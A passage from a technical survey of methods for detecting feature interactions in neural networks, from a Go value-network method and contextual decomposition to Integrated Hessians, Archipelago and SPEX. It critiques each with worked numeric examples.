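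The value network's blocks contain 40 convolutional layers. If the signals from two stones first combine in the twentieth layer, the method can't detect it. As with removal, an empty point can't score, because its input is 0, which makes its share 0.

### The method applied to a single neuron

This example, which is not from the paper, shows what the partner score measures. A neuron has inputs (1, 1), weights (2, 1) and bias −1, and it contributes 1 to the output. The first input is the target.

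With the target present, the neuron computes 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Without it, the result is 0, so the relative change is |2 − 0| / 2 = 1. The second input's share is 1 / (2 + 1) = 1/3, and its score is 1 × 1/3 = 1/3.

The second difference uses the neuron's output after the ReLU, which is 2 with both inputs, 1 with only the first, and 0 with only the second or with neither. The second difference is therefore 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so both measures show an interaction.

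If the bias is 0 instead, the neuron outputs 3 with the target and 1 without it, a relative change of 2/3. The second input's share is again 1/3, so its score is 2/9. The four outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the second difference is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. The second input's score is still two thirds of its previous value, even though the two inputs only add.

Other weights and biases produce larger disagreements:

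| Weights | Bias | Score of the second input | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | −2.5 | 4/3 | 0.5 |
| −1, 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −2, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, the neuron is barely active, so the relative change is large, and the score is four times that of the first row although the interaction is half as strong. In a larger network, a barely active neuron would usually have a small contribution, which would offset this. In the fourth row, the target lowers the neuron's activation, but the formula takes an absolute value, so the score is positive although the second difference is negative.

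The last row worries me least as arithmetic and most as Go.

The target switches the neuron off, so the neuron has no contribution to pass back, and the second input scores 0 even though the two inputs interact. A new stone often matters because it ruins a shape the opponent was relying on, and the method discards any neuron that the stone switches off in this way.

The score also depends on how the network computes its output. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) equals ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₂), so the inputs don't interact in either version. With x₁ as the target, the method still reports x₂ as a partner in the one-neuron version, with a score of 2/9. In the two-neuron version, x₂ scores 0 because x₁ affects only the first neuron, which doesn't receive x₂.

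The score therefore tracks how strongly another stone feeds the neurons that the target stone changes. This is somewhat useful for screening, because two inputs to a ReLU network can interact only if their signals meet in some neuron or pooling step. Sharing a pathway doesn't guarantee an interaction, though, as the neuron with bias 0 shows. A score of 0 doesn't rule one out either, because the method skips silenced neurons and most of the layers.

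### What the students reveal about the value network

Two of the three maps in the final result come from students, so it matters how closely a student resembles the value network. Even a perfectly trained student differs from it systematically. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many explanation methods as ways of removing inputs, states that the function of the visible part of the input with the smallest squared error is the original network's average output given that part. This is the conditional removal described earlier, with the training games as the data, so the student's output also reflects whatever the visible stones reveal about the rest of the board.

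This can create interactions that the value network doesn't have. Suppose the value network's score is 1 if a particular white stone outside the region is present and 0 otherwise, and in the training games that stone is present exactly when two black stones inside the region, a and b, are both present. The best student then outputs 1 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. The second difference between a and b is 1 in the student and 0 in the value network, which uses neither stone.

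The method can also hide interactions. Suppose the value network's score is the product of one stone inside the region and one outside, and the outer stone is present half of the time regardless of the other stones. The best student then represents this interaction as an effect of ½ from the inner stone alone.

The layout separates some pairs of stones that are fairly close together. Stones on the 6th and 14th lines from the same edge are only eight lines apart but never appear in the same 13 × 13 region. A more familiar problem is the ladder, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. Tian and colleagues note that a ladder's outcome commonly depends on stones far from where it starts. A student that doesn't receive those stones can only average over the possibilities. The original network is also unreliable here because it never fully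 mastered ladders.

Real students are also imperfect, even when they receive the same complete input as their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the two match in that case. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough training examples, the student chose the same class as the teacher more than 99% of the time. With ResNet-56, a larger image classifier, agreement stayed far lower, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly. Using larger students barely improved agreement, and similar gaps appeared with another architecture, a larger image collection and film reviews. Stanton and colleagues identify difficulties in optimisation as a key reason.

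A student that performs well on the task may still be a poor copy of its teacher. In some of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. For models that generate text, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was weak and not statistically significant.

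Even high agreement needs a comparison, because two good networks will often agree just by being right. Stanton and colleagues suggest training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement doesn't show that it copied anything specific to its teacher. Someone applying the Go method could run the same check with a second value network.

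Ling and colleagues do not report the prediction error of their students or of the weighted combination. If a student accurately predicted how the value network's score changes when the new stone is removed, this would show that the region contains enough information to predict the stone's effect in typical games. It would not show that the value network uses the same stones, let alone that it combines them in the same neurons, which is what the second stage examines.

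### Labels from four-dan players

Ling and colleagues asked four-dan Go players to label how strongly each stone on the board was related to the new one. The players gave each stone a non-negative number, whether the relationship was cooperative or hostile. Ling and colleagues took the absolute values of their own scores and scaled each set to add up to 1. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0.3633. The players also rated the maps on a scale from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("perfect"), and the mean rating was 3.7, between "acceptable" and "good".

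The Jaccard similarity of two distributions is usually the sum of the smaller of the two values for each stone, divided by the sum of the larger values. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. By that formula, a similarity of 0.3633 means that the players' labels and the method's scores share about 53% of their weight.

It is hard to tell whether 0.3633 is a good result. A map that gave every stone the same score would also reach 0.3633 if the players had marked 53% of the stones, all equally. If they had marked one stone in six, it would reach only 0.09. A tougher comparison would be a map whose scores fall with distance from the new stone, since nearby stones often matter most and the method already favours them. The paper includes no such baseline and no other explanation method. It also doesn't give the number of boards or players, or how similar two players'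 labels were for the same board, which would indicate how high a score to expect.

The rating has a similar problem. The players saw each map before judging it and had no alternative to compare it with, and a strong player can probably find a reason for almost any highlighted stone near a new move. In one published example, the players point to a black stone that works with the new one to escape encirclement, a white stone about to be captured, and another black stone that helps capture it. These explanations fit the position, but they come from the players, not the network.

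The signs of the scores can be interpreted even more flexibly. Ling and colleagues say that a white stone with a negative score lowers Black's chance of winning. A white stone can also have a positive score, perhaps because it is ineffective and White has wasted a move. Black stones can likewise have either sign. If either sign is possible for either colour, the sign can't contradict the interpretation.

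The researchers defend their method by arguing that there is no ground truth to compare its explanations with. Players disagree about the same position, and AlphaGo has made moves that existing Go principles could not explain. The researchers therefore want the explanations to be close to human understanding but not necessarily to match it exactly, and they call evaluating such explanations an open problem. They also choose not to push their maps towards concepts that people recognise, because they think doing so makes some other visualisations beautiful but biased.

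This is right about human labels. A network may rely on stones that no player would name, and a method that reproduced the players' labels perfectly could still misdescribe the network. For the same reason, the favourable rating of 3.7 is only weak evidence for the method.

An analyst can also test the network itself without a human ground truth, by taking stones off the board and running the value network again. The paper reports no such masking test. Measuring the second difference between the new stone and one other stone, with the rest of the position in place, requires the scores with and without the new stone, and the same two scores after removing the other stone. The first two scores are the same for every pair, so testing 100 other stones takes 202 runs. In its games against professionals, ELF OpenGo carried out about 80,000 search steps per move in under 50 seconds, so these runs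 would take negligible computation next to training the students. Zhou and colleagues later used removal to define the interactions themselves in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*.

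## Reading interactions from gradients and activations

Measuring how one Go stone interacts with 100 others takes 202 runs of the network. Masking every pair of bases in a 1,000-base DNA sequence takes far longer, because there are 499,500 pairs. Several methods use the network's weights, activations or gradients instead. Some need far fewer runs, but none computes the exact interaction effects defined earlier, and the difference can be large in small examples.

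### Weights alone

Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs the least computation of these methods because it doesn't run the network. Two inputs can interact only where their signals meet, so the method searches the weight matrices for inputs that feed strongly into the same neurons. The result describes the network in general, not its response to a particular example. It can suggest pairs to test but, like the 2019 method for Go, may also pick out inputs that share a neuron without interacting.

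The method also works only for plain feed-forward networks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that it doesn't apply to networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention, so it can't be used on Go networks or current language models.

### Two streams through an LSTM

Contextual decomposition follows the activations for a particular input. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a list of numbers, the state, after each word. The analyst chooses a phrase, and the method splits every state h into two parts:

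h = β + γ

The β stream holds what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ stream holds everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The output weights then convert β into the phrase's score.

Weighted sums are easy to split, but an LSTM also multiplies numbers. Its gates, which lie between 0 and 1, determine how much of each value to keep. Suppose the phrase contributes p to a gate and r to a value, and the other words contribute q and s. The product is

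(p + q)(r + s) = pr + ps + qr + qs

The method puts pr into β and the other three terms into γ, so the phrase's score is meant to measure the phrase's own effect rather than the effect of removing it.

An LSTM also passes its sums through S-shaped functions such as tanh, which don't expand into separate terms. For these, Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as the Shapley value does. With two parts, the first receives

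½[tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

which is its own effect plus half of the interaction inside the tanh. Some of the interaction with other words thus ends up in β after all. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this division of credit between the chosen words and their interactions as a source of error.

Murdoch and colleagues measure a negation by taking the score of the whole phrase and subtracting the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates. This difference corresponds to the interaction effect of a pair. In an LSTM that rated film reviews with 87.2% accuracy, the differences clearly separated positive negations ("isn't a bad film") from negative ones ("isn't very interesting"). When the same calculation used occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero.

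They also looked for long phrases with the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and compared the scores of positive and negative phrases. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition reached 0.74, plain gradients 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33.

The human labels here, like the Go players' labels, can't show whether a method describes the network correctly. The comparison also favours methods that estimate own effects, because a positive phrase can have a negative removal effect in its context even when the method measures that effect correctly.

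### Splitting a ReLU

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to convolutional networks. At a ReLU, the two streams become

β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

If β is 2 and γ is −3, the neuron outputs 0, which the rule splits into 2 and −2, putting the entire interaction into γ′. The earlier averaging rule would give 1 and −1. Singh and colleagues abandoned it because, in a large image classifier, it gave unrealistically high scores to areas that should not have influenced the decision. The change made little difference in their smaller networks.

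Before the ReLU, the method also divides the bias b between the two streams. The chosen units receive the fraction |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|) of it, where Wβ and Wγ are the weighted sums of the two streams. This split can hide an interaction completely. For example, in the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), if unit 1 is the chosen unit, it contributes 1 to the sum and receives half of the bias, so its score is ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Unit 2 also scores 0.5. Both together receive the whole bias and score 1, so the interaction score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Each input's own effect is actually 0, and the interaction effect is 1.

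If the chosen stream always received the whole bias, the method would score this neuron correctly. But the chosen stream would then be identical to an ordinary run with all other inputs set to zero, except in max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small area. Contextual decomposition is therefore similar to masking. It doesn't save computation either, because scoring one group takes about as much as one forward pass. Its possible advantage is that the rest of the input still influences how the method splits each layer, so the network never has to process a mostly black image.

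### Growing groups of units

Singh and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm that searches for groups of words or image regions worth showing. It scores each word or region separately, selects the best, and extends each selected group by one neighbour at a time. It ranks the extended groups by how much the added neighbour changes the score, and continues until the groups cover the whole input.

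They call this change an interaction score, but it includes the new unit's own effect as well as its interaction with the group. A strongly positive word will therefore rank highly next to any neighbour, even one it doesn't interact with. The search also grows only connected groups, so two distant words appear together only after the algorithm has filled the gap between them or merged the remaining groups.

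For one photograph, an image classifier distinguished "puck" from its other leading answers only after the patch with the puck had merged with the patch showing the hockey player's skates. The network had apparently learned to use skates as evidence for pucks.

Singh and colleagues tested the hierarchies on eleven graduate students, who had to identify the more accurate of two models from their explanations. For photographs, the students beat chance only with the hierarchies, but the differences from the other methods were not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

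In a second test, the researchers altered images of handwritten digits with five kinds of adversarial attack. The order in which pixels joined the hierarchy stayed similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76. When they used occlusion scores in the same algorithm, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.26. They take this stability as a sign that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of the image. It could also be a weakness, since the attacks changed the network's answer and a faithful explanation should show what changed.

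Extending the two streams to transformers, the design behind most current language models, requires a rule for self-attention. In a self-attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can attend to. An analyst can expand the product of weight and vector as in an LSTM. But the weights come from a softmax, so each one depends on all of those tokens, and the analyst needs another convention to divide that dependence between β and γ. The measured interactions would depend partly on this convention, as they do on the convention for the bias. In 2020, Janizek and colleagues considered the extension to self-attention not straightforward.

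### Changing one unit and comparing two maps

Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which Greenside and colleagues published in 2018 for networks that take DNA sequences as input, combine a small amount of masking with gradients. The analyst computes a saliency map, replaces one base with another, computes the map again and subtracts one map from the other. Bases whose scores change may interact with the replaced base.

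If the map consists of removal effects, the change in unit j's score after removing unit i is

[v(N) − v(N \ {j})] − [v(N \ {i}) − v(N \ {i, j})]

which is exactly their second difference with all other units present. A gradient map only approximates this, but a single backward pass scores all positions. For 1,000 bases with three possible replacements each, the complete analysis takes 3,001 maps. Changing two bases at a time would take about 4.5 million runs.

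Two maps of unit scores, one from before the replacement and one from after, are enough to find which units interact with a single target unit under that replacement. For f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), scoring each unit by its slope times its value gives every unit a score of 1. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers unit 2's score to 0 and leaves the scores of units 3 and 4 at 1, so unit 2 is unit 1's partner. For f₂, the same two maps would identify unit 3.

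Janizek and colleagues note that the method needs inputs with only a few possible values. DNA meets this condition, and so does a Go board, where each point is black, white or empty.

Gradient maps can still miss an interaction in one direction. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2) has a second difference of 1 at (1, 1), so its inputs interact. Removing unit 1 switches the neuron off, so the score of unit 2 falls from 1 to 0 and the method correctly detects the interaction. Removing unit 2 leaves the neuron active with the same slope, so the score of unit 1 stays at 2 and the method detects no interaction. Comparing the scores in both directions, or confirming the candidates by masking, guards against this.

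Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe two further problems. A gradient measures the effect of changing a base by a small fraction, which is impossible in a real sequence, and this adds noise to the map. Effects that look like interactions may instead be additive effects in combination. They recommend statistical tests, or a fixed convention for separating the additive part of the function from the interactions. The fixed baseline in the definition of I(S) is one such convention.

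### Integrated Hessians

The Hessian of a network is the table of its second derivatives. The entry for i and j gives how fast the slope for xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes, so it measures interaction for very small changes. However, the Hessian at the input itself can miss large interactions because the function may be flat there, just as a plain gradient can miss large effects.

Janizek and colleagues avoid this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives unit i the score

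φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where x′ is the baseline. This score is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it among all the units. For two different units i and j, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

The diagonal entries Γᵢᵢ also contain a first-derivative term. Each row adds up to φᵢ, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′).

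The Integrated Hessians paper uses the example of a network for exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The plain Hessian is also zero, because the function is flat near all four on/off combinations. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1, 1), where each input alone would raise the output but the two together cancel.

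DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network that rated the same sentence negative relied mostly on negative interactions such as "movie not". The method also found positive interactions between several negative adjectives about the same film, which is the redundancy between criticisms described earlier.

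### Why the ReLU needs smoothing

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. The whole interaction in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) comes from that bend. Sampled points along the path will almost never fall exactly on the bend, so an estimate based on second derivatives at those points will almost always be zero.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus when computing the explanation, without retraining:

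softplus(z) = (1/k) log(1 + e^(kz))

(The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would give the mirror image.) A larger k brings the curve closer to a ReLU but makes the bend sharper. For a single neuron, the paper proves that the number of sample points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of k, so doubling k can require up to four times as many points. With k = 10, a neuron whose weighted sum is 0 outputs about 0.07 instead of 0. That error is small for one neuron, but errors can add up across the many neurons in a deep network. The explanation describes the smoothed network, so an analyst should check that the smoothed network's v(N) and v(∅) are close to the original network's.

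The method has a speed advantage only with many units. Janizek and colleagues tested it with 5, 50 and 500 inputs. They found it slower than most alternatives with 5 inputs but more practical with 500, because a graphics processor can compute the Hessian's entries in parallel. For 500 inputs and 1,000 examples, they estimated that approximating the Shapley interaction index from 200 random samples would take 1,000 hours. An analyst studying the interactions of a single unit needs only one row of the table.

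To test accuracy, they trained a network on synthetic data with ten inputs and 20 known pairwise interactions, then removed the interactions in the order each method ranked them. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions in the fewest removals for all five interaction types. But the curve's caption lists the Shapley interaction index, which took more computation, as an exception. The result therefore supports Integrated Hessians as a fast substitute for that index, but not as a more accurate one.

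### A pure product with single-unit terms

The diagonal entries of the table need careful interpretation. Janizek and colleagues call Γᵢᵢ the main effect of unit i, meaning what remains after subtracting its interactions with all other units. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline 0, neither unit changes the output alone, so one would expect both diagonal entries to be zero.

The first application gives φ₁ = x₁x₂/2. This still depends on both inputs, so the second application splits it equally between them, giving ¼ to each. The same happens to φ₂, so all four entries are ¼, and half of the pure interaction ends up in the single-unit terms.

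For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the share is even larger. The last row of this table is the limit for a very sharp softplus:

| Function at (1, 1) | Own effect of each unit | Interaction effect | Each diagonal entry | Each off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.173 |

The last two functions have the same output for every combination of zeros and ones, so every index based on masking gives them the same scores. Integrated Hessians gives them different scores because it also uses inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which never occur when the inputs are words or Go stones.

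Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain where the single-unit terms come from in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They write interaction effects as functions of continuous inputs and call these functions "synergy functions". The methods differ in how they distribute each synergy function. The product x₁x₂ has only one synergy function, which is x₁x₂ itself. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 assigns all of it to the pair, while Integrated Hessians assigns ½ to the pair (its two off-diagonal entries together) and ¼ to each unit.

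Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that, under a continuity condition, how a gradient-based method treats products of powers, such as x₁x₂², determines its result for every function that a power series can represent. With baseline 0, the Integrated Hessians entry for inputs i and j is the value of such a product times aᵢaⱼ/m², where aᵢ and aⱼ are their exponents and m is the sum of all exponents. For x₁x₂², the diagonal entry for x₂ is 4/9 of the value, although x₂ has no effect alone. For a product of ten different inputs, the diagonal entries add up to only a tenth of the value.

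The table is still useful for finding which units interact. For f₁, the entry for units 1 and 2 is ¼ and the entry for units 1 and 3 is 0. To find what a unit does by itself, it is better to run the network to get v({u}) and v(∅) than to read the diagonal.

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) also explain an attribution, but remove the leak. They leave unit i in place, mask different sets of the other units, and use Shapley values to measure how much each of those units influences i's score. Unit i's individual effect is its score when all the other units are masked. For x₁x₂, that effect is 0, and each unit receives ½ from the other.

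With Shapley values as the scores, this method gives unit a in the three-unit example an individual effect of 1, plus 1.5 from b and −0.5 from c. Each of these two contributions is half the corresponding Shapley-Taylor pair score. With gradient-based scores, the influence of i on j can differ from that of j on i. The method requires masking again, and Baniecki and colleagues compute the values exactly for fewer than 20 units and recommend sampling for more.

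The test of the method used CLIP, a network that rates how well a text matches an image. Each test image combined four labelled photographs, and the score was the share of each object name's interaction that fell on the correct photograph, with 0.25 expected by chance. When the text named all four objects, an existing gradient method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, because its single map can't show which word belongs to which photograph. The new method scored 0.84. An explicit second-order method, exCLIP, scored 0.86 but took much longer.

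### Second-order scores for language models

Baniecki and colleagues also applied their method to Gemma 3, a language model from Google. In one medical prompt, the word "embolism" made "pulmonary" more important, while removing "pulmonary" would have made "embolism" more important. They describe this part as a demonstration on a few prompts and say that a proper comparison would need faithfulness measurements.

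Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to score the tokens that led a language model to its next token. The score of token i is

Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Kᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the predicted position. Kᵢ measures how much masking token i changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Sᵢ estimates the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token.

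HETA uses the Hessian but doesn't identify which tokens interact with each other. Its curvature term, Sᵢ, uses only the block of the Hessian that relates token i to itself, whereas interactions between tokens appear in the other blocks. For the function x₁x₂, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0, so Sᵢ would be 0 for both inputs even though they affect the output only by interacting. Kᵢ does respond to interactions, but like a removal effect it merges them into one number. The method estimates Sᵢ from the product of the Hessian and a random vector, and this product also contains the blocks for all other tokens. Keeping those blocks would provide a list of candidate partners for little additional computation, though only for small changes around the input.

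The full calculation requires a lot of computation, so by default Pramanik and colleagues approximate the Hessian with 64 components within windows of 512 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they compute second derivatives only in the last six layers. They acknowledge that their method takes more time and memory and is less efficient on long texts.

The paper reports large gains for HETA over nine other methods. On one faithfulness measure, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J on a data set of long-range word relations, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. A second test joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. The score was the attribution on the relevant words minus the attribution on the story. HETA scored 4.80 for GPT-J, and the runner-up, ReAgent, scored 3.60.

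The second result is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues state that the scores for each text add up to 1, and HETA's scores can't be negative, so the difference should never exceed 1. The labels for the relevant words came from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, although a table caption describes the labels as human annotations. Even a correct result in this test would show only that HETA gives more weight to the relevant passage, not that it identifies which of the passage's words the model combined.

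## Estimating interactions from masked inputs when there are many units

Computing every interaction effect among n units takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, one for each set of kept units. Second differences take far fewer runs if the analyst measures them in a single context, such as the one with all other units present:

| Units | Runs for all interaction effects | Runs for all pairs in one context | Runs for one target and every other unit |
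|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 40 |
| 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | 19,307 | 392 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 500,501 | 2,000 |

The last column is 2n, which is small enough to be practical even for a large network. Someone who wants to explain a single unit should therefore start with this screen and use the more elaborate estimators only for questions they can't answer with it.

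### A screen for one target unit

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the complete input and on the input without the target u to get the target's removal effect.
2. For every other unit j, run the network without j and without both j and u. The drop between these two scores is the target's removal effect when j is absent.
3. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 1. This gives the second difference between u and j with all other units present.

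In the three-unit example, the removal effect of a is 2 with both other units present, 1 without b, and 5 without c. The second differences are therefore 2 − 1 = 1 for b and 2 − 5 = −3 for c.

The screen misses redundancy among three or more units. If the score is max(x₁, x₂, x₃) and all three inputs are 1, removing any two of them changes nothing, so unit 1 appears not to interact with the others. Repeating the screen from the baseline, adding units instead of removing them, gives unit 1 a second difference of −1 with each of the others. The two screens together take 4n runs, or 784 for an image of 196 patches.

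To cover the contexts in between, an analyst can draw random sets S of the other units and run the network on each set with and without the target unit u. The difference between the two outputs, D_u(S), is the target's effect in that context. The analyst then fits a linear regression that predicts D_u(S) from which units are present. If each unit is present half the time, independently of the others, the coefficient of unit j estimates the average second difference between u and j over all contexts.

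Fitting the regression for a to all four contexts in the example gives coefficients of 2.5 for b and −1.5 for c. Every prediction is off by 0.75, because a model with one term per unit can't represent the three-way effect of −3. Large errors on held-out contexts can therefore point to higher-order interactions, although they can also mean the sample was too small. With 196 patches, ordinary regression needs at least 196 contexts, or 392 runs, and preferably several times as many. Lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, can work with fewer if the target interacts with few other patches.

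Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured both kinds of second difference in a network that controls a robot arm from camera images, joint readings and a written instruction. Each unit was one type of input during one phase of the task, and the output score was the probability of completing the task. Each run repeated the whole task in simulation, because changing an early input alters what the cameras record later. They measured pairs of units both with everything else present and averaged over sampled contexts, with small and large contexts represented evenly.

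For pairs with a negative interaction, the later input added about 3.3 times as much to success when Kim and Park had replaced the earlier input as when they had left it in place. Some increase follows from the definition of a negative interaction, so only its size is informative. Noise is also a concern because they used 32 runs for each condition when everything else was present. A success rate from 32 runs has a standard error of up to 0.09, and a second difference between four such rates has one of up to 0.18 if the rates are independent. Kim and Park used the same random seeds for all four conditions, which may reduce the error in the second difference.

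Sampling contexts for every pair requires many more runs of the network, so some researchers select candidates first. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, ranked words and image patches by a score based on gradients and attention, kept the top fraction of each, and tested only pairs of one word and one patch. Each pair then took four runs per sampled context. As in Dhamdhere and colleagues' shortcut, this selection discards a word with a low score even if it interacts strongly with a patch. The rejected words and patches also stay masked in every context, so the measured interactions may not hold in the complete input.

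### Archipelago: every pair in two contexts

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, apply the two-context idea to all pairs. Their method, Archipelago, scores a pair by the average of its squared second differences:

½ [Δᵢⱼ(∅)² + Δᵢⱼ(N \ {i, j})²]

Squaring prevents effects of opposite sign from cancelling. In the three-unit example, the scores are 8.5 for ab, 4.5 for ac and 2.5 for bc. For 196 patches, the calculation takes 38,614 runs, so the researchers first divided their images into superpixels.

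Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into groups that don't overlap. If a interacts with b and b with c, all three form one group. The score of a group G is v(G) − v(∅), its joint effect when nothing else is present, which includes its members' own effects. Tsang and colleagues chose this score because "bad" and "awful" in the same review have a positive interaction, and marking the pair as positive would mislead readers. The group score for the two words is negative, as readers would expect.

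If no interactions cross group boundaries, the group scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The user decides how many top-ranked pairs to merge, and merging too few can leave scores that don't add up to this total. With only ab merged, the example gives 5 for the group and 0 for c, although the total is 4. With all pairs merged, the example gives a single group with a score of 4, which only restates the total. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Archipelago as a comparison method, fixes the number of groups at five.

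Because the method skips some contexts, it has to assume that no interaction among more than three units depends on some of them being present and others absent. Tsang and colleagues argue that a blank token has no meaning and so is unlikely to interact with real words. But a unit's absence can matter even if the blank has no meaning. For example, in the function x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), unit 4 suppresses a combination of the other three. Units 1 and 2 interact when unit 3 is present and unit 4 is absent. When units 3 and 4 are both present or both absent, the second difference for units 1 and 2 is 0, so Archipelago gives the pair a score of 0.

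On four synthetic functions of 40 inputs, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. On three of them, the other methods did little better than chance. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed those functions for the contexts Archipelago tests, but the result does show one advantage of testing a pair with every other unit present. Each of the three functions contains an AND of 20 present units, so a pair in the AND interacts only when the other 18 are present, which almost never happens in a random context.

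They also tested the assumption on real networks, by adding random contexts to the average and checking whether the top-ranked pairs changed. The ranking changed considerably between the first context and the second, then quickly settled. The settling is weak support for the assumption, because each additional context has less weight in the average and would change the ranking less anyway. The large change at the start is more informative, because it means that the top pairs with everything present differ from the top pairs when the baseline context is also included.

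### Sampling estimators and the shapiq library

The open-source library shapiq collects exact and approximate methods for computing the standard indices. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compare two of the library's main estimators, SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*.

SHAP-IQ uses every run for every pair. For the Banzhaf interaction index, where each unit is present half of the time, the estimate for a pair is four times the average of v(S), with the sign of v(S) flipped whenever S contains exactly one of the two units. A thousand runs give an estimate for all 19,110 pairs of patches. However, the error grows with the size of the outputs, even if no units interact. If every output is exactly 10, all interactions are 0, but after 1,000 runs the estimate for a typical pair is off by about 1.3.

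KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression with a term for each interaction. It is more accurate, but a regression that includes all pairs of 196 units has 19,307 coefficients and needs a correspondingly large number of runs. A third method in the library, SVARM-IQ, divides the samples into groups before averaging to reduce the error.

All three list the interactions in advance, which limits the order they can reach. A thousand units have about 166 million triples.

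### SPEX: finding the interactions without listing them

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. The method describes the output score with the Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all sets S of kept units

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all sets T

The coefficient F(T) compares the outputs when an even number of the units in T are present with those when an odd number are. In the three-unit example, F(ab) is 0.625 and F(abc) is 0.375. Apart from their signs, the coefficients are the functional ANOVA terms for units that are each present half of the time. An analyst can convert them into interaction effects:

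I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S

For ab, this gives 4 × (0.625 + 0.375) = 4, the value from the direct calculation.

Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients because each one is an average over many outputs, so small errors in the outputs stay small instead of accumulating as they do in interaction effects. The search for the large coefficients works as follows:

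1. Draw eight random groups of units. Each selection of these groups defines a mask, which keeps a unit if an odd number of the selected groups contain it. There are 256 selections and so 256 masks. Transforming the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each Fourier coefficient belongs to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of units flipped in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. The coefficient of T changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the units in T. Several such flips produce a pattern of signs that identifies T.
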